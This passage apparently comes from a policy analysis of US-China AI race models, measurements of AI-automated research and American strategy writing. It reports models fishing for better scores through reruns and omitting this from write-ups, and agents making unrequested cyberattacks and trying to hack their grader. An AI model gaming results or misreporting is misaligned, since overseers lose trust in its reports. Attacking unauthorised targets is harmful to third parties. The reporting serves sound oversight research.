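Even strong denial usually failed to prevent a hundredfold lead driven by an explosion, and it delayed that lead by little more than a year. Both policies act on chips, markets and learning from use, while an explosion widens the technology gap directly. Strong denial prevented about a quarter of explosion-driven leads if the follower acted early, roughly twice as many as if it acted when the lead reached fivefold. Denial worked much better against leads without an explosion, although the percentages for those leads come from only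 about 80 runs.

A follower would probably struggle to carry out full-stack denial. The policy resembles American controls on chip exports to China, which a leader imposes on a follower. In Sytsma's simulations, the follower has to impose similar controls on a country five times as rich. A follower that controlled a scarce material or a vital step in making chips might manage it, but most would have little to withhold.

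The importance of acting early also makes the situation more dangerous. A follower that waits for proof that the gap is widening may find that economic measures no longer work, and may then consider force. The leader could promise to use its future strength gently, but it could not bind itself to keep that promise. James Fearon calls this a commitment problem.

Sytsma leaves out alignment failures, misuse and loss of control, and presents all these results as conditional on countries avoiding them. That is a serious limitation, because almost all the hundredfold leads depend on an intelligence explosion, when control would be hardest. A leader might lose control of its AI well before the ten years were up. Accidents could also change who wins. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that in a world where AI accidents are normal, a country only modestly better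 at withstanding them could build up a decisive edge over time.

### How much safety racers give up

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of an AI race that centres on how much risk teams choose to take, a decision the countries in Sytsma's model don't make. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a skill level between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

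The teams also have a level of enmity, e. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety slightly becomes a little more likely to win, but also a little more likely to cause a disaster if it does. The teams keep cutting until these two effects balance. With n teams, that happens at

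safety = μ ÷ (e × n)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. For two bitter enemies, with e and μ both equal to 1, the safety level is one half and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams it is 80%. If the two teams are only half as hostile, they take full precautions and the danger disappears. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge.

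More surprisingly, they find that knowledge of the teams' skill makes the race more dangerous. If the two bitter enemies each learn their own skill, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. When everyone's skill is public, the strongest team knows how close its nearest rival is and gives up just enough safety to stay in front. Its safety level equals its lead divided by e. A team that leads a bitter enemy by 0.3 takes only 0.3 of full precautions, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster.

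This seems to count against inspections, since inspectors who monitor a country's chips may also reveal how close it is to winning, but the model leaves out the main purpose of inspections, which is to let each side confirm that the other is holding back. The teams in the model can't agree to stop and can only choose how carefully to race. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach.

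### Whether to race at all

In a simple example that adds the option to hold back, two governments each choose whether to try to build superintelligence. If both hold back, each gets 0. The winner of a race gets +1 and the loser −1, but in a catastrophe they each get −10. A government that races alone causes a catastrophe with probability p and otherwise wins. If both race, they cause a catastrophe with probability q, and otherwise each has an even chance of winning.

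A lone racer can expect (1 − p) − 10p, or 1 − 11p. Racing against a rival that holds back is therefore worthwhile only if p is below 1/11, about 9%. A government that holds back while its rival races will suffer either defeat or catastrophe, and can expect −1 − 9p. If both race, victories and defeats cancel out on average, and each can expect −10q. The next table shows the results for two sets of beliefs about the danger.

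| What the government and its rival do | p = 5%, q = 10% | p = 10%, q = 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| The government races alone | +0.45 | −0.1 |
| Both race | −1 | −1.5 |
| Only the rival races | −1.45 | −1.9 |

With the lower risks, a government does better to race whether its rival holds back (+0.45 rather than 0) or races (−1 rather than −1.45). This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both governments race and get −1 when they could both have had 0. With the higher risks, a government still does better to race if its rival races (−1.5 rather than −1.9), but it does better to hold back if its rival holds back (0 rather than an expected loss of 0.1), which makes this an assurance game.

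The governments assign the same values to victory, defeat and catastrophe in both games. Only the risks differ, and nobody can observe them in advance, so the governments' beliefs about p and q determine which game they are in.

Their beliefs may also differ. Suppose American officials believe the lower risk estimates and Chinese officials the higher ones. The United States will race whatever China does. China would prefer joint restraint, but it expects the United States to race and so races too. Evidence of danger that convinces only one of them will not stop the race. Each government also has reason to distrust the other's warnings, because one that privately thought the danger was small would gain by frightening its rival into stopping.

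Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived danger is rising, and cite open letters and opinion polls. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. But these sources show the views of researchers and the public, and the officials who would decide whether to race may see the risk quite differently.

Even in an assurance game, restraint can require a lot of trust. When p is 10% and q is 15%, a government should hold back only if it thinks there is more than an 80% chance that its rival will too. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, that threshold was only 11%. It is higher here because racing alone is just 0.1 worse than joint restraint, while being left behind is 0.4 worse than joining the race. If both governments came to believe that p was 15% and q was 20%, the threshold would fall to 35%, so better evidence of danger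 could make up for weaker inspections.

The 9% threshold depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. If the loss were 100 instead of 10, racing alone would be worthwhile only if p were below about 1%. Arthur Compton's limit of three in a million would be appropriate for a government that considered catastrophe more than 330,000 times as bad as victory was good.

### What shared catastrophe changes

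Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, describe the switch between the two games more generally. Their two countries can develop AGI at a normal pace or speed up and neglect safety. The first to get AGI receives A, and the other receives B. If either speeds up, both pay a shared cost, c. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival speeds up still has some chance, x, of coming first. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

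(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

and in an assurance game if the left-hand side is smaller than c. That side is what a country can expect to gain by speeding up while its rival does not. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 30%, the gain is 1.6. The two countries are then in a prisoner's dilemma if they put the shared cost at 1, and in an assurance game if they put it at 2.

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) reaches a similar turning point through a series of games between the United States and China. In the first, the two countries would get the most economic growth by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other, so both choose sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs, repeated play, and the option of a preemptive strike, each of which makes the competition worse. Finally, Root adds risks that threaten both countries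 and accumulate over time, including misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous systems. These could create the conditions for cooperation to limit the spread of AGI.

The two-government example helps explain why a shared danger can have this effect. If p and q are both zero, one side's gain is always the other's loss. If both race, each gets 0 on average, the same as if both hold back, so neither gains from an agreement. A small shared risk makes mutual restraint better for both, but each is still tempted to cheat. A larger risk removes the temptation to cheat on a partner that keeps its word. The danger gives the rivals a common interest only if both believe in it.

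Root found that repeated play makes competition worse, but game theorists usually expect repetition to help. If two countries meet repeatedly with no known end, each can punish the other for cheating. Abraham and colleagues explain that AGI weakens this logic because its arrival ends the game. In their repeated game, cooperation can still last if a normal pace of development brings good returns in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round. If the chance of its arrival rises from 10% to 50% a round, the expected gain from speeding up weighs nine times as much against those interim returns. This suggests that governments will find an agreement easier to keep while AGI seems far away.

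### When a rival is already racing

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that fear of catastrophe stops restraining anyone once a race is under way. If a rival is going to race anyway, a government that drops out is still exposed to the rival's mistakes. If the government's own decision doesn't change the chance of catastrophe, its choice depends only on how it values winning over losing, no matter how severe the catastrophe would be.

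Tan calls the resulting conditions a "suicide region", in which rational governments deploy AI even though they expect it to do them more harm than good. A worse catastrophe makes this region larger. Tan also predicts that smaller disasters would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything.

The argument is correct if a second racer adds no danger, but that is a strange assumption. A second project adds another system that could escape control, and it puts pressure on the first to hurry. If each racer adds even slightly to the danger, the size of the catastrophe matters again. In the example with two governments, when p is 10%, a government facing a rival that races should drop out if its own entry would add more than nine percentage points to the risk. If the loss from catastrophe were 100 instead of 10, an increase of less than one point would be enough.

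The room for an assurance game also depends on how much risk the second project adds. One project carries a 10% risk, and two independent projects carry a combined risk of 19%, which is nine points more. With independent risks, a government should therefore stay out whatever its rival does if p is above 10%, and race whatever its rival does if p is below 9%. Trust would decide the outcome only when p is between 9% and 10%. This range is wider in the second column of the table because that column assumes that the risks largely overlap.

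Tan suggests making developers liable for the harm they cause and having the winner share the prize. Liability would be hard to impose on a great power. A promise to share the benefits would reduce the loser's fear, but only if the loser believed the promise.

Roussel and colleagues model a race between two countries in which one may be ahead. They assume that racing brings a 15% risk of catastrophe, and vary how far one country leads, how much the winner gains, how bad a catastrophe would be and how uncertain the technology is. Sometimes both countries do best to pause, sometimes both race, and sometimes the result depends on trust. In another outcome, which they call "Subversion", the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the country behind keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it.

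A race is most likely when the two countries are nearly level. Doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes a pause more attractive, since neither country can be sure that racing would bring victory. But a paused leader can still win in this model, so a "pause" is closer to proceeding with full precautions than to giving up the technology. The results therefore support caution by a leader more than they support a lasting ban.

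### Inputs that nobody has measured

Each of these models takes the value of winning as given, though it is one of the main points in dispute. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that the winner of a race may not gain a decisive strategic advantage. If victory were worth only +0.2 and defeat −0.2 in the example with two governments, racing alone would be worthwhile only if p were below about 2%. A government that doubted that winning would bring dominance could therefore refuse to race at a level of risk that a government expecting dominance would accept.

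The models also treat each country as a single calculating actor, although a president, a general and the head of an AI company might value victory very differently. Abraham and colleagues list other limits of their model: both countries have the same information, neither can benefit from coming second, and private companies have no separate role. They add that racing could cause small accidents whose political effects slow development, which would reduce the advantage of hurrying.

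Precise results can hide how little anyone knows about the inputs. In the example with two governments, raising p from 8% to 10% changes whether a government would cheat on a partner it trusts, and no expert can estimate the risk of losing control that precisely. Researchers can measure some of the other inputs, including how much AI already speeds up AI research and how far ahead one country is of another.

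## Measurements of automated AI research and of national leads

### Two tests of whole research projects

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, asked two leading models to invent a better way of refining an AI model after its main training. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

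On a generous reading, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower, and at similar training times the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from techniques Sol had already learned. The technique Anthropic's Fable 5 devised did not improve performance.

Both models also exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model being trained. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. An agent saves much less time than it seems to if a person has to recheck everything it reports.

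Two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but they still did not match it. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. So the models had trouble both coming up with a good idea and implementing one. The comparison is demanding, though, because SDPO is a published human success, and many human researchers with the same budget would also have failed to invent anything as good.

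Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions that, unlike the work Epoch gave its models, have no score to improve. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when a model's input no longer resembles its training data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI use and a separate budget for chips. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agent's work.

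The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People intervened only for logistics and one bug in the surrounding software. Most of the project's collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had begun with sensible hypotheses, similar to the ones the authors had tried first, but dropped them after small and weak experiments. One agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When the agents' reviews of their own drafts were negative, they added caveats and continued. Both finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways when Kirgis and colleagues gave it one of the questions.

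The sample was very small, only two papers, and the graders knew an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't know how much AI development at the leading companies depends on open-ended research. If most progress comes from improving well-defined scores, agents that write bad conference papers could still greatly speed it up.

### What the companies measure

The companies' own figures cover far more work, but they mostly measure activity. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent-workday is one agent running for eight hours. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although the company also had more chips by then. An agent can spend eight hours on a mistake,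 so these figures don't mean that OpenAI has effectively quadrupled its staff.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, using a list from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) that divides AI research into more than sixty tasks under six headings: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. In January the agents mainly wrote code. By August they were doing more of every type of work, including monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of their output. Output is a poor measure of planning, since a decision that redirects a month of work may take only one sentence to write. But OpenAI reports that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

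OpenAI published newer measurements in November. Agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Their performance varied even within engineering. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has made the most thorough attempt to measure AI's overall effect on the pace of AI progress. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). They tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, which, taken literally, means AI alone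 would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level.

The estimate is very uncertain. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmark scores give 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check METR's reasoning. Anthropic removed that evidence, saying it could help other AI developers move faster.

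Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the document, Anthropic put the factor just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. Earlier evidence from the company was weaker. In May, METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and for counting a missing answer as a "no".

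A controlled experiment avoids some of these problems. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using a randomly assigned AI model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to do as well as those with the older Opus 4.6 did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This compares two AI models, so the gain over working without AI could be larger. But the task has a clear measure of success, and METR calls the experiment a pilot.

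### Why faster coding need not close the loop

AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies. An intelligence recursion would also require it to decide what research to do. Suppose a research team spends 40% of its time coding, 30% running experiments, and 30% choosing what to try and interpreting the results. By Amdahl's law, making coding and experiments ten times as fast would make research as a whole 2.7 times as fast, and making them instantaneous would raise that only to 3.3.

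Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, applies the same logic to how much code companies produce. If other work is a strict bottleneck and used to take half of everyone's time, then faster coding can at most double the output of useful code. A company whose output has grown much more than that either has sped up the other work or is writing a lot of code that adds little. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the argument's assumptions.

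Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete, based on the time a person would need. Newsroom America (2026), in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, reports that models are still improving exponentially at some tasks. METR also tested work that depends more on judgment by asking models to design new tests of AI ability, which is a normal part of AI research, but its staff found none of the designs useful.

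Running many experiments could partly make up for poor judgment. A researcher who can try a thousand ideas doesn't need to know in advance which ten are good, provided that something reliably identifies them afterwards. This works best when the goal is to improve a score and each trial is small. Some of the most important decisions about a new model require trials that each take thousands of chips for a month, and the approach works badly for those.

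### The mathematical results

AI has recently solved some of the hardest problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, which seems hard to reconcile with its failures at AI research. In October 2026 an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, October 2026). In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, compared with a previous record of four in a whole year.

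Some of these results needed new ideas. One was OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, found that the proof contained a completely new construction. So the failures that Epoch and Kirgis et al. observed don't mean that AI is incapable of originality.

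However, in mathematics people had already chosen the problems and could recognise a solution, often with the help of software that checks proofs. OpenAI gave one unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and it solved or made progress on 372 (about 9%). That is impressive when a wrong answer does little harm, but the same success rate could make AI research prohibitively expensive if each attempt used a large share of a company's chips and took an expert days to judge.

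Some AI research resembles mathematics, including the search for faster algorithms. AI chips mostly multiply matrices, and an OpenAI system has found a multiplication method in which the number of operations grows more slowly with matrix size than in any earlier method. But such a method may be faster only for matrices much larger than those in real models, so it might not speed up training.

A better reason to doubt the negative findings is that they may be out of date. The models that failed the two research tests were older than the ones that produced many of the mathematical results. However, there is some evidence about newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

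### How far ahead the leading country is

The best downloadable models are Chinese, and the best American models are closed. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores to estimate that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best downloadable American model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The three-month lag therefore reflects the gap between open and closed models as much as the gap between countries.

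The gap is wider in cybersecurity, which matters more to a military. Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

The United States has a much larger lead in compute. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that about 75% of the computing power in their dataset was in the United States and about 15% was in China. Their figures are from March 2025 and cover only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing power, so the true shares could be rather different. Companies can also rent chips abroad, so a chip's location doesn't determine which country benefits from it.

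A comparison of released models can understate the American lead, because companies use their best models internally before releasing them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that one could argue from Anthropic's public models alone that progress has not sped up, apart from one sudden jump, but that the acceleration is clear when its unreleased models are included. Developers may also train models to do well on familiar benchmarks, which would make a follower look closer to the leader than it is.

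It can also overstate the lead. Chinese companies may have unreleased models, and a comparison limited to downloadable models leaves out any better ones that they keep closed. A government may lack access to its own companies' best models or be slow to adopt them. Spies who stole a leading model's weights would close the gap in a day, although their government would still have fewer chips to run the model on.

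### What a lead of months is worth

In METR's original measurements, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months. At that rate, models with a three-month lead can complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as the rival's models can, and models with a lead of six to seven months can complete tasks about three times as long. The leader could use this advantage to win customers and find software flaws that the rival misses. But the rival would reach the same level before most armed forces could buy and deploy a new weapon.

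Faster progress makes a lead of a given length more valuable. At twice the earlier pace, which is roughly METR's estimate for Anthropic, the leader makes six months' worth of progress in three months. At the tenfold pace that Hendrycks and colleagues assume, it makes two and a half years' worth in the same three months. Current measurements are far below tenfold, but Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

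The follower can also use AI to speed up its research. If China's best models are three months behind, its ability to automate research is also three months behind, and the lead stays at three months unless something else slows China down. Its smaller supply of chips is the most likely obstacle, especially if compute becomes the main limit on automated research. A lead of a few months would therefore be decisive only if progress became several times faster and the leader could turn that progress into military or economic power before the follower's own research sped up.

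## American strategy writing on decisive advantage

Government policy depends less on the actual value of a few months' lead than on what officials believe it is worth. American officials and their advisers have written a great deal about this, but their texts carry very different authority. Congress and the president set policy, official commissions and congressional witnesses only advise, and think tanks and company leaders have to compete for attention. Advisers often claim that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the others, but this claim is much harder to find in law or presidential policy.

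### Law and presidential policy

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 commits the government to continued American leadership in AI research. The United States could meet that aim with its rivals close behind. In the defence authorisation act for 2026, Congress went a little further and ordered the Pentagon to set up a committee to study the path to AGI, but that doesn't necessarily mean Congress thinks AGI would be decisive.

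An executive order President Trump signed in January 2025 made it US policy to sustain and enhance America's "global AI dominance", and his AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens with the statement that the United States is in a race to achieve it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes the Trump adviser David Sacks on what winning would mean: "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's." This kind of dominance is closer to market share than to a decisive strategic advantage. The administration wants to keep it indefinitely, but it would last only as long as other countries kept buying American technology.

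The plan calls for research on how to understand and control advanced models. It treats AI's unpredictability mainly as an obstacle to using it in defence and other work where lives are at stake, and does not discuss a system that people can no longer stop.

Some of Trump's advisers don't expect AGI soon. One of them, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea that it is imminent "a distraction". Under President Biden, according to Transformer, key officials came to believe that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly and would give lasting dominance to whoever got there first. These beliefs lead to different policies on chips. An official who expects a decisive lead sees selling advanced chips to China as arming a rival, while one who thinks AGI is far off sees it as spreading American technology.

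The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order in September that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". A federal document that promises American leadership in Super Intelligence may therefore be about ordinary chatbots, so official vocabulary is now a poor guide to what the government believes.

On the same day, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a one-page pact that Trump called "morally binding" and that provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. The White House was responding to a series of safety failures and evidently accepts that AI systems can misbehave, but it left the companies to police themselves.

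Three days later, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president did not want China's help. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had earlier written that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any other nation set the global standard. On that view, American leadership is itself a safety measure, so it is very hard to argue for giving up any of the lead for the sake of safety.

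### Commissions and witnesses

Congress created the National Security Commission on AI in 2018. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, who later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*. In their 2021 final report, the commissioners warned that the United States was unprepared and that China's plans, resources and progress "should concern all Americans". They recommended a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. They also wanted the country to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips.

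The commissioners worried more about AI making mistakes in weapons than about AI escaping its makers' control. They asked the government to affirm that only people can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. The report came out only the year after OpenAI released GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of what officials now think about superintelligence.

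The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China, went much further in November 2024. Its first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to acquire AGI. The commissioners defined AGI as AI that surpasses the sharpest human minds at every task, which most writers would call superintelligence. They proposed multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for the supplies those companies need.

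The commissioners' recommendation is the clearest official call for the kind of race that Katzke and Futerman criticize in *The Manhattan Trap*. The commissioners did not specify how large an advantage AGI would bring or how long it would last. Jacob Helberg, one of them, told Reuters only that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. The recommendation also has no provision for loss of control, whereas Arthur Compton's physicists had to work out whether their bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

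Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now works for an AI policy group, told the House committee on competition with China in June 2025 that the United States and China are in two races. One is a commercial race for an economic, military and geopolitical edge, which he wanted the United States to win through deregulation and faster deployment. The other is a race to superintelligence, which he thought nobody could win and humanity could at best survive. He therefore favoured a narrow dialogue with China on superintelligence, and perhaps a treaty if each side could verify that the other was complying.

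Beall wants a lasting American lead in ordinary AI but doesn't think a lead in superintelligence would be worth having. This position is attractive to politicians because it lets them be tough and cautious at the same time. But companies use the same chips, researchers and models to pursue both technologies. A model that can do a week's programming for a customer can do the same for the people building its successor. Beall's proposal therefore needs a dividing line, such as a limit on training or on automated research, and each country would have to accept it even when crossing it would help commercially.

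Other witnesses have focused on chips. In Senate testimony, Feith (2026), a former Trump administration official, quoted Vladimir Putin's remark that the leader in AI "will become the ruler of the world". Feith himself argued more narrowly that computing power will probably decide the competition, and that the United States and its allies have much more of it. Chhabra (2025), who moved from Biden's White House to Anthropic, told senators that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Both described a lead that the United States could lose through bad policy, which is hard to reconcile with Putin's claim that the leader will rule the world.

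### A lead of one to three years

Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" (2024) is much more explicit than any of the official texts. Aschenbrenner claimed that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and compared it to the American-led coalition's advantage in the Gulf War of 1991. The coalition had weapons perhaps 20 or 30 years ahead of Iraq's and won the ground war in about 100 hours. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive and might even overcome nuclear deterrents.

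The comparison shows what a generation's lead in weapons can do to an army without nuclear arms, but it isn't evidence that a lead of a year or two in AI would produce such a lead in weapons. That would require an intelligence explosion and factories that can keep up with it.

Aschenbrenner took the risk of losing control of AI seriously, and wanted a comfortable American lead partly to give researchers time to solve the problem. The lead would last a few years, and the United States would use it to offer rivals a share of the benefits in return for rules against the spread of superintelligence. The aim was a lasting settlement on American terms.

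Washington think tanks usually write about leads smaller than a decisive advantage. CNAS (2025) recommended enforcing export controls more strictly and working to make the United States other countries' preferred AI partner. The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposed both measures to protect American leadership and using the government's AI dialogue with China to draw up guidelines on automated AI research. The two governments would also prepare ways to verify compliance, so that they could make a deal if they later wanted one.

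### Amodei's case for slowing down while ahead

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warns of catastrophe more directly than any official, and also holds that China must not get ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has been improving drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. The second is that a group of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to break into the system grading them. The attacks did little damage, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

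Amodei proposes three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Governments would help, because parts of such an agreement would be legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Companies would keep training models throughout, but would spend more time making each one safe.

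*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". On this view, Chinese projects would either run the misalignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent, or avoid them and be able to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. American companies can therefore slow down only as much as their lead over China allows.

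That rule leaves very little time. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the danger, but Raschka put the American lead at about three months. If the United States halved its pace and China kept to its current one, China would draw level after six months, and the slowdown would have gained three months. Slowing by a different amount would change when China caught up but not the time gained, because a slowdown that uses up the lead gains exactly the length of the lead unless China slows down too. The United States could gain a year by running at half speed for two years, but it would stay ahead only if China's pace fell below about 63% of its present level.

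China's progress might slow if American companies slowed down. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese companies would then have less to copy or steal. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) distinguish the abilities that Chinese developers build at home from those they derive from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on a better model's output). Nobody has measured how much of China's progress depends on copying or theft.

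In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States should guard its advantage in computing power rather than a few months of research. It has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and as AI improves, that power provides more AI researchers, experiments and AI workers. On this view, a country that slows down can speed up again later. The argument would be weaker if export controls failed, or if China pooled its chips while American companies kept theirs separate.

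### The proposed law

Amodei has been asking for binding rules since at least June 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he complained that AI advances far faster than political institutions can respond. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that he wanted mandatory testing for risks including loss of control and automated research.

The November essay, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five elements for a federal law:

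- companies must assess the risks of their models
- outsiders must test and audit them
- evaluators must work inside the companies
- speed limits must prevent full recursive self-improvement
- government and industry must pace the frontier as a whole

Under the speed limit, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could also block risky training. A 90-day wait is about as long as Raschka's estimate of the American lead, but it would delay progress by less than 90 days because people and older models could continue the research.

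Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the law would let states pass stricter safety rules in most areas, and that a company that obeyed it could still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness. Amodei also backs three bills on chips and export controls, because a slowdown at home is easier to defend if China has more trouble catching up.

Amodei rejects a full pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and because AI has great benefits and can, Amodei believes, be built safely. Amodei does want the United States to seek coordination with China, and welcomed the White House's steps towards an incident hotline, but would keep the export controls in place. The difficulty, as Salib (2026) points out in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, is that China will not agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second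 place. It is unclear whether Amodei wants the American lead to be permanent. A lead that only buys time for safety could end once the safety problem is solved, but a lead meant to keep authoritarian states from dominating has to last as long as they remain authoritarian.

Critics have attacked the plan from both sides. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thinks it concedes too much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks it does far too little, because making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed, American development would resume, but only as fast as necessary to avoid losing.

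Lifland's criticism is the more damaging because it follows from Amodei's own premises. If alignment needs at least another year, and American companies should slow down by no more than their lead of a few months, the remaining time has to come from an agreement with China or from slowing China down.

### How dangerous a Chinese lead would be

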